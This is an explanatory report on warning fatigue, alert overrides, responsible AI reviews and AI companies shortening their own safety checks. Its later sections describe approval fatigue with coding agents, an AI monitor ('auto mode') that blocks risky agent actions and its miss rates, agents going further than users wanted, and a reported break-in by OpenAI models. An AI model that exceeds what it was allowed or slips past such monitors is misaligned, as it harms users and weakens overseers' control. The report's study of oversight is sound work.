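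The researchers asked 451 developers who had overridden a warning in the previous week why they had done so, and 113 replied. About half of the respondents blamed the tool. Fifty said it had flagged something that was not a secret, such as dummy test data, and another seven said the flagged material was already in the code before they touched it.

Forty-one of the 113 respondents admitted that the secret was real. Sixteen had already removed it, nine intended to, and 16 did not plan to. Another 15 respondents answered in their own words. If the survey is representative, developers knowingly leave a real secret in place after about 7% of all warnings, far fewer than the override rate alone might suggest.

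Developers who planned to leave a real secret in place mostly thought it was harmless. They most often explained that it was not for a live product or that it protected nothing valuable. Rahman and colleagues warn that attackers can use a minor secret to reach more important systems. Developers may know more about what a secret opens than the tool can detect, but they don't necessarily know what an attacker could do next.

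The nine who intended to remove the secret later gave more practical reasons, and could choose more than one. Four did not know which solution to use, three feared missing a deadline, and three had found removal too difficult in the time available. The company's records also suggest that removal was difficult. Developers who removed a secret made an average of 6.6 upload attempts before they succeeded, compared with 2.6 for those who eventually used a one-time override.

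Tools can store secrets such as passwords outside the code, but they take effort to learn. Neil, Mungara and colleagues (2025), in *It Should Be Easy but*, watched 21 master's students use such tools to replace a password written into a program. All but one had handled secrets at a company. When a tool's instructions were inadequate, participants searched elsewhere or tried workarounds. A company that forbids secrets in code may therefore also need to give its developers usable instructions for storing them elsewhere.

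Rahman and colleagues' records show what professionals did at work, but the developers' explanations are less certain. Nobody checked whether the alleged false alarms were false, and a developer who has overridden a warning has an obvious reason to call it a false alarm. The researchers surveyed only people who had overridden warnings, so they could not compare these developers with colleagues who removed the secret.

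The records also don't show whether the main problem is a few people or the process. Among developers who had received a warning, 20% accounted for 85% of the potential secrets that got through. These developers might be careless, or they might work on files that trigger many warnings. Configuration files, which hold a program's settings, made up 14.6% of the files the tool scanned but 62.1% of those it flagged.

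### When asking is not enough

A developer whom a client asks to store passwords securely can copy a standard solution. Privacy rules often require more thought about the particular product. Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Sorry for bugging you so much*, gave 30 professional developers up to five hours to work on a health app. Three of their tasks raised privacy problems under European law:

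- When a patient asked to close their account, the developer also had to remove or anonymise their data in the backups.
- A search tool for doctors must not show them the records of every patient in the system.
- The app needed users' consent before it could send them advertisements.

Ten developers had instructions that did not mention privacy, ten were told to comply with privacy rules, and ten were told the same and could consult a privacy expert by chat. Of the 90 solutions, 79 broke the rules. The researchers counted three privacy-compliant attempts out of 30 in the group without privacy instructions, six in the group with only the instructions, and eight in the group with an expert. That makes 17 attempts, but only 11 solutions complied, so some of the attempts presumably fell short.

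The instruction and the expert therefore seem to have helped only a little. Participants found the rules complex and relied heavily on existing code. Only four of the ten who could consult the expert explicitly asked whether their work complied, although most participants had little confidence in it. Some were afraid of being a nuisance. In the launch example, a responsible AI specialist who waits for questions might never hear that an answer in the questionnaire is out of date. Having the specialist contact the team first would probably help.

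The participants were professionals doing tasks that resembled real work, but they were using an unfamiliar program in a laboratory and had no customers to answer to. With ten people in each group, the experiment is better at revealing the difficulties developers face than at measuring how much an expert helps. Developers might also find it easier to question a colleague they knew.

### Coding assistants and the first instruction

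Many developers now ask an AI assistant to write code and then review the result. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched them complete security-related tasks with an assistant. None mentioned security in their first instruction to the assistant, including those who had just explained the relevant dangers in the interview.

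Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI assistants lead developers to think about security when they review code rather than when they write it. A developer who writes a login page by hand has to decide how to store the passwords, but one who asks an assistant for the page can leave that decision until the code is finished, or never notice that the assistant has made it. By then the page works, the deadline is closer, and a security review is one more task before release. The engineers they studied also tended to trust security-critical code about as much as routine code.

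The study had no comparison group working without assistants, so it cannot show that assistants caused the omission. In the 2017 password experiment, where students had no AI assistant, none of them stored passwords securely without an instruction either. The new difficulty may be that a developer has to pass the security request on to the assistant as well as remember it. Among the 15 participants in the study of assistants, years of experience did not reliably predict who handled security well, but a sample that small could easily miss a difference.

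The harm from not asking an AI assistant for security also depends on the assistant. The participants used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced with stronger models. If a newer assistant hashes passwords without being told to, not asking for it does less harm. Leaving out instructions could still matter for requirements the assistant can't know, such as which employees may see a customer's address.

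Some engineers took their own precautions: they restricted what the assistant could do, kept templates with security instructions, or asked it to look for remaining problems once the code worked. Bappy and colleagues found these methods effective when people used them. Like the shadow security of office workers, these precautions were informal and depended on individual initiative, so a colleague on the same project might use none of them.

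## What happens when warnings and approval requests come too often?

When Rahman and colleagues asked developers why they had overridden a warning about a secret, about half said the tool had flagged something harmless. But people can also stop noticing accurate warnings because they have seen them so often, which psychologists call habituation. One common explanation is that the brain forms a model of anything it encounters repeatedly and responds less to whatever matches that model. Habituation is involuntary, whereas a developer who decides that a tool is unreliable is making a judgment, which may be correct.

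### Habituation to security warnings

Anderson, Vance and colleagues measured habituation with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity. When people saw the same warnings again, activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply. It fell less for pictures of ordinary software. The researchers concluded that habituation is a natural result of how the brain works rather than laziness or carelessness. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, describes a later experiment in which activity dropped dramatically as early as the second viewing.

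To test whether attention to warnings recovers overnight, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) scanned 15 people's brains while tracking their eyes on five consecutive days. Attention recovered partly between days, but not enough to make up for the overall decline. Participants' eyes paused at an average of 9.1 points on an image on the first day and about 7.4 on the fifth. Attention declined more slowly for warnings that changed their appearance, for example by turning red, growing or jiggling.

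These participants looked at 260 images a day while lying in a scanner, which is unlike ordinary work, so the researchers ran a second experiment on 102 students' own phones. Each weekday for three weeks, the students chose three apps from an app store, installed them and ranked them. Before each installation, the store showed a warning that listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app whose warning listed one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos, and a quiz confirmed that the students knew which four. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

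At the start, students rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%. Everyone had passed the quiz, so ignorance can't explain the decline. Some students may have decided that the warnings didn't matter after installing a few dangerous apps without ill effects. But that would apply equally to both groups, so the gap between them is good evidence that attention matters too. Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and three weeks is too short to show whether people would eventually ignore the changing warnings as well.

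Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* describes two field experiments and an fMRI experiment in which people who had grown used to ordinary notifications paid less attention to security warnings. This could happen even when they could consciously tell the two apart. Making the warnings look different or require a different response helped. In the launch example, the engineer might therefore pay less attention to an alert about leaked addresses after getting used to meeting reminders and chat messages in the same corner of the screen.

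### How people respond to browser warnings

People still heed many familiar warnings, so habituation doesn't fully explain how they respond. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used anonymised reports from the Firefox and Chrome web browsers to study about 25 million warnings that people saw while browsing normally. Some warned of phishing sites or sites that spread malicious software (malware). Others, called SSL warnings, appeared when the browser could not confirm that its connection to a site was private. The table shows how often people continued to the site anyway.

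| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The malware and phishing warnings were nearly always right, and most people obeyed them. Many SSL warnings appeared because a harmless site was misconfigured, and people ignored them much more often. This fits the idea that people learn which warnings to trust, though the warnings also differed in appearance and in the danger they described.

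The two browsers' SSL figures differ partly because Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a person who leaves one suspicious site but visits another nine times. This person ignores one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) but nine of ten in Chrome (90%). People may also have paid less attention to Chrome's warnings because they saw more of them. Chrome users dismissed the most common SSL error more often and faster than the others, with about half of those dismissals taking less than 1.7 seconds.

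Expertise did not reliably make people more careful. Users of Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, ignored 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, while Windows users ignored 8.9%. Yet Linux offers no special protection against phishing. With Chrome's malware warnings, however, Linux users were more cautious than Windows users.

Making a warning harder to dismiss had less effect than its designers expected. Firefox users had to click three times to get past an SSL warning, but 84% of those who made the first two clicks also made the third. Most had apparently already decided to proceed. Later work put the benefit of such extra steps at 2% to 15%, depending on how complicated they were.

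*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes a redesign of Chrome's SSL warning. The new version replaced the technical wording with a short, plain message, made the safe choice a bright blue button and made the other option less prominent. In a field experiment, 58.3% of people obeyed the new warning, compared with 30.9% for the old one. The new wording in the old layout achieved only 32.1%, so almost all of the improvement came from the layout. After Chrome adopted the design for everyone, the rate rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later.

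The researchers mainly wanted people to understand the warning, but they did not achieve this. They asked people whether ignoring it while checking their email might let a hacker read the email or give the computer malware. Only 49.2% of those shown the new text correctly chose the hacker. This was better than the 37.7% for Chrome's old text, but no better than guessing. The new text also did not help people understand which of their data was at risk.

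A good layout can therefore persuade people to obey a warning they don't understand. That is useful when the warning is usually right, but it would also make people obey false alarms. The lasting improvement at Chrome is also a poor guide to the effect of frequent warnings, because most users saw an SSL warning no more than once a month. The students with the phone apps saw several warnings a day, and their caution faded within three weeks.

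### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose the company in the launch example adds an automatic check to every change its engineers make. Of 1,000 changes, 10 are harmful, and the check catches nine of them. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 990 changes, which makes 99 false alarms. Only nine of its 108 flags, or one in 12, are right. The second column shows the results if the company reduces the false-alarm rate to 1%.

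| Per 1,000 changes | 10% false-alarm rate | 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless changes flagged | 99 | about 10 |
| Total flags | 108 | about 19 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 48% |

In general, if a proportion p of changes is harmful, and the check flags a proportion s of the harmful changes and f of the harmless ones, the share of flags that are right is:

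ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

When harm is rare, the false-alarm rate (f) matters far more than the share of harmful changes a check catches (s). If the first check caught all ten harmful changes instead of nine, 10 of its 109 flags would be right, still only 9%. A smaller share of flags is also right when engineers improve and make fewer harmful changes. If only one change in 1,000 were harmful, the flags from the check with the 1% false-alarm rate would be right about 8% of the time, no better than the first check's flags were at the original rate of harm.

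A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each of the 108 flags needs 36 hours, 33 of them for harmless changes. There is a 40% chance that the first ten flags are all false alarms. If they are, the reviewer has spent more than three hours without finding anything, and may reasonably expect the eleventh to be false as well. A reviewer who dismisses every flag without reading it makes the right decision 99 times out of 108. The time saved is obvious the same afternoon, but the nine mistakes may not come to light for months. With the better check, about half of the flags reveal a real problem, so the reviewer has reason to keep reading them.

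Changing the colour of the flags might counter habituation, but it would not make them more accurate. Reviewers who have learned that 11 out of 12 flags are wrong will soon learn that the recoloured ones are wrong just as often.

### What doctors do with drug alerts

Hospitals have dealt with overly frequent warnings for decades. When a doctor orders a drug, software checks the order against the patient's record and shows an alert if it detects a possible danger, such as an allergy. The doctor can usually override the alert and give a reason. Ignorance or indifference probably doesn't explain most overrides, because doctors are highly trained and a mistake can kill someone. Researchers have gone back to patients' records to judge whether the overrides were sensible, which nobody did for the developers who dismissed warnings about secrets.

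*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors and other prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Expert reviewers considered between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending heavily on the type of alert.

One of the larger studies, by Nanji and colleagues, examined 157,483 alerts, according to HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*. The table gives its results for six alert types, using figures from Poly and colleagues' review.

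| What the alert was about | Prescribers overrode | Reviewers considered the override appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a drug with one on the approved list | 85.0% | 57% |
| The patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| The patient's kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| An allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| An interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% |
| A duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney function alerts at almost the same rate. The allergy overrides were nearly always justified, often because the patient had already taken the drug safely, while the kidney overrides were nearly always wrong. A company that knew only the override rates would treat the two alerts alike, but it should make the allergy alert more accurate and find out why people ignore the kidney alert.

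Some of the alerts that doctors ignore are as inaccurate as the invented check with 108 flags. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, researchers reviewed 382 alerts about 20 drugs and judged only 7.3% clinically relevant. They chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure for all alerts is probably higher.

Some evidence also suggests that the number of alerts matters. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* describes 4,120 kidney alerts over three years. Prescribers who received more than 20 of them overrode 90.5%, while the rest overrode 70% on average. More than 20 in three years is not many, but the same system produced over 197,000 alerts of all kinds, or about 115 per prescriber. If habituation spreads between similar messages, the other alerts may have caused much of the overriding. The prescribers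 with the most kidney alerts may also have had different patients, but greater knowledge of those patients is unlikely to be the main reason they overrode more alerts, since reviewers considered only 29.4% of 289 sampled overrides appropriate.

Inappropriate overrides can seriously harm patients. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden alerts about drug interactions and found 158 of the overrides inappropriate. Those 158 overrides put patients at risk of sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin. Only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at whether patients were harmed, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse effects.

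The judgments of appropriateness are less reliable than they seem because each research team wrote its own criteria, though reviewers within each study usually agreed closely. The 496 overrides and Nanji and colleagues' data come from the same three years, yet reviewers judged 68.2% of the interaction overrides appropriate in one study and 12% in the other. The samples also differed, so it is hard to know how much of the gap is due to the doctors. Hospitals can make alerts about the most serious dangers impossible to dismiss, but that would be a poor way to handle an alert that is usually wrong.

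### Approving what a coding agent does

Developers now face a similar stream of decisions when they supervise coding agents, AI systems that write code and run commands. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before most changes and commands. *Anthropic's Beyond permission prompts (2025)* warned of "approval fatigue", in which people who constantly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

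The company's first remedy was a sandbox, a closed area in which the agent can work freely. The developer decides in advance which folders the agent may change and which servers it may contact, and the agent asks only when it needs something outside those limits. In Anthropic's internal use, this reduced permission requests by 84%. But a sandbox takes work to maintain, because developers have to configure it for each new ability they give the agent.

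By March 2026, Claude Code users were approving 93% of requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users let the agent work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give it more freedom.

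An approval rate of 97% does not prove that people have stopped reading, because a perfectly attentive developer would also approve 97% of requests if that share were harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed before starting work, so they evidently read some requests. But a plan is easier to object to, since a developer may reject it for reasons unrelated to safety.

Anthropic tested attention more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

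The decline is consistent with habituation. But even at the start, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so repetition within the session can't explain most of the failures. Some testers may already have been in the habit of approving requests from their ordinary work, and others may not have recognised the danger. They also knew they were in a test environment rather than their own project, so they had less reason to worry. Developers protecting their own company's data might do better.

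Anthropic's second remedy was auto mode, in which another AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands in the same experiment, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had stopped.

Auto mode also shows the tradeoff between reducing false alarms and catching dangerous actions. Its fast first stage is deliberately overcautious, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flags. Anthropic measured the rate of false alarms on 10,000 actions from its own employees' work, and the rate of missed dangers on 52 real cases where the agent went further than the user wanted. The last two rows of the table apply those rates to 1,000 actions, assuming that 10 are dangerous, as in the earlier calculation.

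| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Blocks per 1,000 actions | about 93 | about 12 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 10% | 68% |

On these assumptions, for every 1,000 actions, the second stage lets through about one more dangerous action and removes about 80 false alarms. That is probably worthwhile if a person would otherwise have to deal with all 93 blocks. Auto mode also makes false alarms less disruptive, because a block normally goes back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the task. The developer has to take over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

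Anthropic sells Claude Code and ran most of these tests itself. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure could be considerably higher or lower. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with auto mode (2.4%). But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

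Auto mode did much worse in an outside test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on 253 actions that the agent took in response to deliberately ambiguous instructions. Auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. The test used an older model and far more ambiguous requests than most developers would make, so its results don't contradict Anthropic's figures, but they suggest that those figures depend heavily on how clearly people say what they want.

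Anthropic still recommends that developers personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The testers' results suggest doing these reviews before a long run of routine approvals rather than after, although even testers who were still fresh missed most of what they were supposed to catch.

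## How do AI product teams treat internal responsible AI reviews?

A responsible AI review takes a product team much longer than the second or two needed to approve an agent's command, and it often comes just before a launch. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of how people at companies handle this and similar work, such as testing models for unfairness. The work had become much more routine since about 2023, but more than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies gave it a lower priority than other AI development.

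### From volunteers to standard procedure

In 2019, few companies had a formal responsible AI review. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in late 2019 who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Fourteen worked on it alone, and 11 volunteered for it on top of their official jobs. Most said their employers acted only under outside pressure, so some got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if investigative journalists found out about a problem. Asked about an ideal future, most interviewees imagined a compulsory review before the release of new features. At a workshop on the early findings, several groups also wanted a veto that nobody could overrule.

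In studies from before 2023, many developers had never tested a model for unfairness, and those who had often did so after a public scandal or after stumbling on a problem. Many companies have since introduced compulsory reviews, usually without giving reviewers a veto. More recent studies describe in-house test procedures, specialist staff, oversight committees and risk limits that a product must meet before launch. At some companies, good documentation counts towards employees' performance targets.

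Most of the evidence for this change compares different people at different companies, so part of the apparent change may come from whom the researchers interviewed. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The interviews showed a general shift towards treating AI ethics as important, though a team can consider a review important and still rush it.

### Less important than the launch

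Studies from 2019 and 2025 describe much the same obstacles. Responsible AI staff often have to work to a product team's schedule, which may leave time for only a superficial check. Managers often object when the work would cost money or delay a launch, and start-ups find it particularly hard to spare anyone to do it. Some of the staff who run these procedures fear that a lack of time is turning the process into box-ticking.

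More than 120 of the studies also found that even the people responsible for the work often lacked the training for it, and more than 100 found that guidance was too abstract to apply to real products. A product manager who has to state whether a system is fair to all its users may be willing to answer but not know what a good answer would contain.

These counts show how often researchers heard a complaint, not how many companies have the problem. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people work and question them as they go, and only two ran controlled experiments. People who work in responsible AI also have a reason to say that it needs more staff.

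Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's fairness toolkit is among those the studies examine. All nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed, and they began their search with 45 papers they already knew. These ties to the industry and the research could make their account of progress too generous, although they are blunt about how poorly companies support the work. Few of the studies deal with generative AI, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic remain largely unstudied, so what outsiders know about them comes mostly from documented incidents.

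### Watching one company's teams

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, worked with a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI processes. Between April and November 2023, they spent about 22 hours in meetings and working sessions and interviewed five employees. The organisation's governance team had prepared templates, training and step-by-step instructions, and coached their colleagues.

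Teams largely ignored the responsible AI assessment templates. One developer said she would use them only if she had to, and one team filled them in afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. A data scientist using a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation but completed the part about data sources, which helped with her immediate task. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings that governance staff were invited to.

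When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage has led people to associate responsible AI with race and gender. A team whose model has nothing to do with either may then see no need to think about privacy or safety. The product manager in the launch example could easily reason this way about a chatbot that answers questions about orders, even though it can give a customer's address to a stranger.

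A shorter template would do little for a team that thinks the subject is irrelevant. The team that completed its template after making its decisions may not have thought the subject irrelevant, but its answers came too late to influence those decisions.

The researchers studied a single organisation and mostly observed its meetings, which they could only document in notes because they were not allowed to record. Data scientists may have talked about harms elsewhere. But the presence of researchers and governance staff should, if anything, have prompted people to raise harms in the meetings, which makes their silence more telling. Three of the researchers also co-wrote the review of 161 studies, so the two sources are not fully independent.

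### An experiment with stories of harm

The same researchers then tested whether a vivid example could get unmotivated practitioners to think about harm. People who find responsible AI tedious rarely volunteer for a study of it, so the advertisements mentioned only the evaluation of machine learning models. The researchers also tried to screen out applicants with a strong interest in responsible AI. Twenty-nine practitioners produced usable results, although five of them turned out to be committed advocates of responsible AI.

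Each participant did two exercises from Microsoft's impact assessment guide, listing harms that a system of their own might cause. They did the first without help. In the second, a tool showed them two short AI-written stories about harm from their system. The researchers randomly assigned participants to either plain stories or "sticky stories", which they designed to be concrete, surprising and severe.

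In one sticky story, software that schedules lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its repairs. The lift eventually breaks down, trapping the one employee who depends on it. The table shows the averages for each group.

| Average per participant | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first exercise, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
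| Minutes on the second exercise, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first exercise | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Harms listed in the second exercise | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in the second exercise | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The two kinds of story were about the same length, so reading time probably explains little of the difference, though participants could ask for extra stories. A participant who worked on code generation spent two minutes on the first exercise and listed no harms. After reading the sticky stories, this participant called one very implausible, but then conceded that such a model could be biased towards English.

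All participants did the exercise without stories first, so practice or tiredness could have affected their second attempt. Because this applies to both groups, comparing the groups is more reliable than comparing the two exercises. The results are good evidence that a vivid, relevant example can make people think harder for 15 minutes.

The study is much weaker evidence about what participants do at work the following month. They were thinking aloud in front of a researcher, in a single session of about an hour. Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 of them. Nine replied, including six who had read sticky stories. Those six described changes such as stricter data checks, but nobody verified the changes, and people who had changed something had more reason to reply.

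The effect could also wear off. Nahar and colleagues designed surprising stories because practitioners had grown numb to familiar ones, such as those about biased hiring software. Like the students with the phone apps, a team that has to read two shocking stories before every release may be numb to those too by the tenth release.

A longer list of harms also doesn't necessarily make a product safer. A dramatic story may lead someone to list an unlikely harm and overlook a dull one, such as an outdated access permission. In a separate check of 240 stories, an AI judge rated 89% of the sticky ones relevant to the system, compared with 98% of the plain ones. A company could test whether the stories help by giving them to some teams but not others over several releases and comparing which faults each group fixes.

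### Reviewers without the power to refuse

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews conducted between February and July 2023 with 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. At companies with more established programmes, the review had become part of the release process. Product teams had to submit documents such as risk assessments and test results, and specific people approved the product at several stages. Some reviews had started as optional and became compulsory with support from senior leaders. One interviewee described the review as "just another thing that teams have to go through", alongside checks for privacy, security and accessibility. Even a team that takes the review seriously may decide to launch with a harm it has found.

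In some reviews, senior leaders read the documents closely enough to question data that might have been cherry-picked, and teams had to make essential changes before release. In most cases, though, the product team made the final decision. An applied scientist who joined a major project three months before its launch summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

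Ethics staff had much more control over what the company measured than over what it changed. Measuring a problem rarely gets in the product team's way, but fixing it may delay the launch or remove a feature. One ethics team got a fairness measure added to the system its company used for testing product changes, but a member of the team remarked that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". An interviewee in the study also described a dispute in which the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product. The product team kept the feature, which it thought would help sell the product, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

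Legal requirements were the most effective way to change a product team's plans. One interviewee said a single lawyer could override any amount of disagreement from executives by declaring something a legal requirement. Ethics staff also had some success when they could present a harm as a product defect, or when a scandal had made leaders nervous. Other problems rarely received attention, so Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics". One product manager said there was virtually no way to get a fairness improvement made if there was no legal risk and the change would significantly harm the product's results.

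Many interviewees did not want the final say. They saw their job as giving good information to product managers, who also have to consider cost and usefulness. This approach has some merit, since a reviewer who can stop a launch without personal consequences may do so too often. But it works only if product managers believe the decision is theirs.

Many AI product teams apparently don't engage with internal responsible AI reviews. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management in several countries. Earlier research, based largely on accounts from product managers' colleagues, portrays product managers as gatekeepers who decide what a company releases. The product managers in this study saw themselves more as guardrails who uphold standards that senior leaders have set.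 They could review their own work or protect private data without special support, but they needed the organisation's backing for audits and launch delays.

In one survey, some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely where leaders were committed and the company had principles for using AI. The survey cannot show that leadership caused the difference, because companies with committed leaders may also have more money or stricter regulators. Respondents also included people who used AI tools in their daily work but did not build them into products.

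A reviewer may therefore leave a decision to a product manager who thinks it belongs to someone more senior. In the launch example, the responsible AI specialist comments on the outdated answer about customer records. The product manager forwards the file to the director, who sees no formal objection and signs.

Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed only people who worked on AI ethics, and many admitted that they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions. They may therefore have overestimated or underestimated their own influence.

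### Completed every time, with no effect on the product

Staff can carry out a company's policy faithfully without achieving its purpose. Organisational researchers call this means-ends decoupling, as distinct from a company announcing a policy that its staff never carry out. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on work by Bromley and Powell, who suggest that means-ends decoupling is more common where results are hard to measure. Results in AI ethics are hard to measure because, for example, nobody can count the leaks that a questionnaire has prevented.

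Suppose the company in the launch example releases 20 updates in a year, and for each one the product manager answers all 40 questions, the specialist comments and the director signs. The completion rate is 100%, but the reviews may not have changed the model customers receive. The engineers may have finished the model before anyone opened the questionnaire. The team may have kept postponing every comment to the next release. Or the specialist may have approved a description that no longer matched the model.

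*VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes problems that came up during a year of preparing release decisions at BNP Paribas, a heavily regulated French bank. An engineer would run the tests and bring a summary slide to the review meeting, where the reviewers could not examine the figures. When one reviewer asked what lay behind a model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI, someone had to search a 209-line log for the ten responses that had produced the score. Staff also wrote the release documents after the tests, so the documents might no longer match a test that someone later repeated or updated.

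The team built a dashboard that lets reviewers open a score to see the tests and responses behind it, and that labels each exported document with the test run it came from. In a trial, ten people answered questions about test results in an average of 30 seconds with the dashboard, compared with 56 seconds with the raw files. Most of them were research staff rather than compliance reviewers. The trial did not examine whether release decisions improved, and reviewers may be unable to act on a bad score even if they understand it sooner.

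A company may have reasons to keep a review that doesn't affect its products. Deng and colleagues cite Edelman's research on American discrimination law, which found that vague rules encouraged companies to set up formal procedures. Courts treated these procedures as evidence of proper care, even where the companies' practices had not changed. Waldman later observed a similar pattern in privacy law. If regulators treat AI reviews the same way, complete review records will protect a company even if the reviews don't make its products safer for anyone else.

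Completion rates cannot reveal this problem, but other evidence could:

| Evidence | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the assessment and of the main design decisions | Whether the team could still have changed anything | Some teams think early and write late |
| What happened to each concern a reviewer raised | Whether concerns lead to repairs or only to promises | Reviewers may stop raising concerns they expect to lose |
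| The product before and after the review | Whether anything changed | Other work in the same weeks also changes the product |
| Deliberate mistakes in a few practice files | Whether reviewers notice errors in what they approve | They may catch obvious mistakes and miss subtle ones |
| Faults that emerge after launch | Whether the review missed them or the team launched anyway | Many harms never come to the company's attention |

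The distinction in the last row matters because a better test helps only if nobody knew about the fault. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that people inside the companies already knew about problems that dominated the news after the release of generative AI products, but the companies had not made fixing them a priority.

### Teams that prepare for the review

An approval without changes can also be a good sign. A team that expects awkward questions may solve a problem before the reviewer sees the product, and the file will then look the same as one from a review that achieved nothing. Ahlawat and colleagues report that where review was an established part of release, product teams expected it and so had to think about potential harms in advance. Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which teams looked for biased data and possible effects on marginalised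 groups while they were still defining the problem their model should solve. Earlier research had found that teams often neglected fairness at that stage.

The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence for low priority. In the interviews, it comes from people who work on AI ethics rather than from the product teams. Another interviewee in the same study said product teams nearly always left responsible AI to the very end, so this person focused on fixes that were still possible by then and spent less time recommending bigger ones, such as collecting new data. Both accounts could be accurate, since the eight companies' programmes were at different stages.

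A team that expects a review may also learn which answers get approved without thinking any harder about the product. A company could check by introducing the review in some product lines several months before others, then testing the products as they arrive, before a reviewer has commented on them. If the teams that expect a review bring safer products, the review is useful even when the reviewer changes nothing. In the launch example, a product manager who knows that the specialist always asks which customer records the model can read might ask the engineers on day 1, while they still have a week to change the model's access.

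## Where have AI companies skipped, shortened or reinterpreted their own safety checks?

The largest AI developers disclosed some of their known incidents themselves, and others came to light through journalists' sources or watchdog groups. In the table, "admitted" means the company has acknowledged the main facts, "reported" means journalists heard them from people inside the company, and "alleged" means critics claim a breach that the company disputes or has not conceded.

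| Case | What happened to the check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Skipped | Admitted, after a denial |
| OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o, May 2024 | Squeezed into about a week | Reported |
| OpenAI's flattering update, April 2025 | Testers' doubts overruled | Admitted |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Safeguards left out under a disputed reading | Alleged |
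| OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | No public decision on whether the strictest rule applied | Break-in admitted, breach of the rule alleged |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | Replaced | Admitted |
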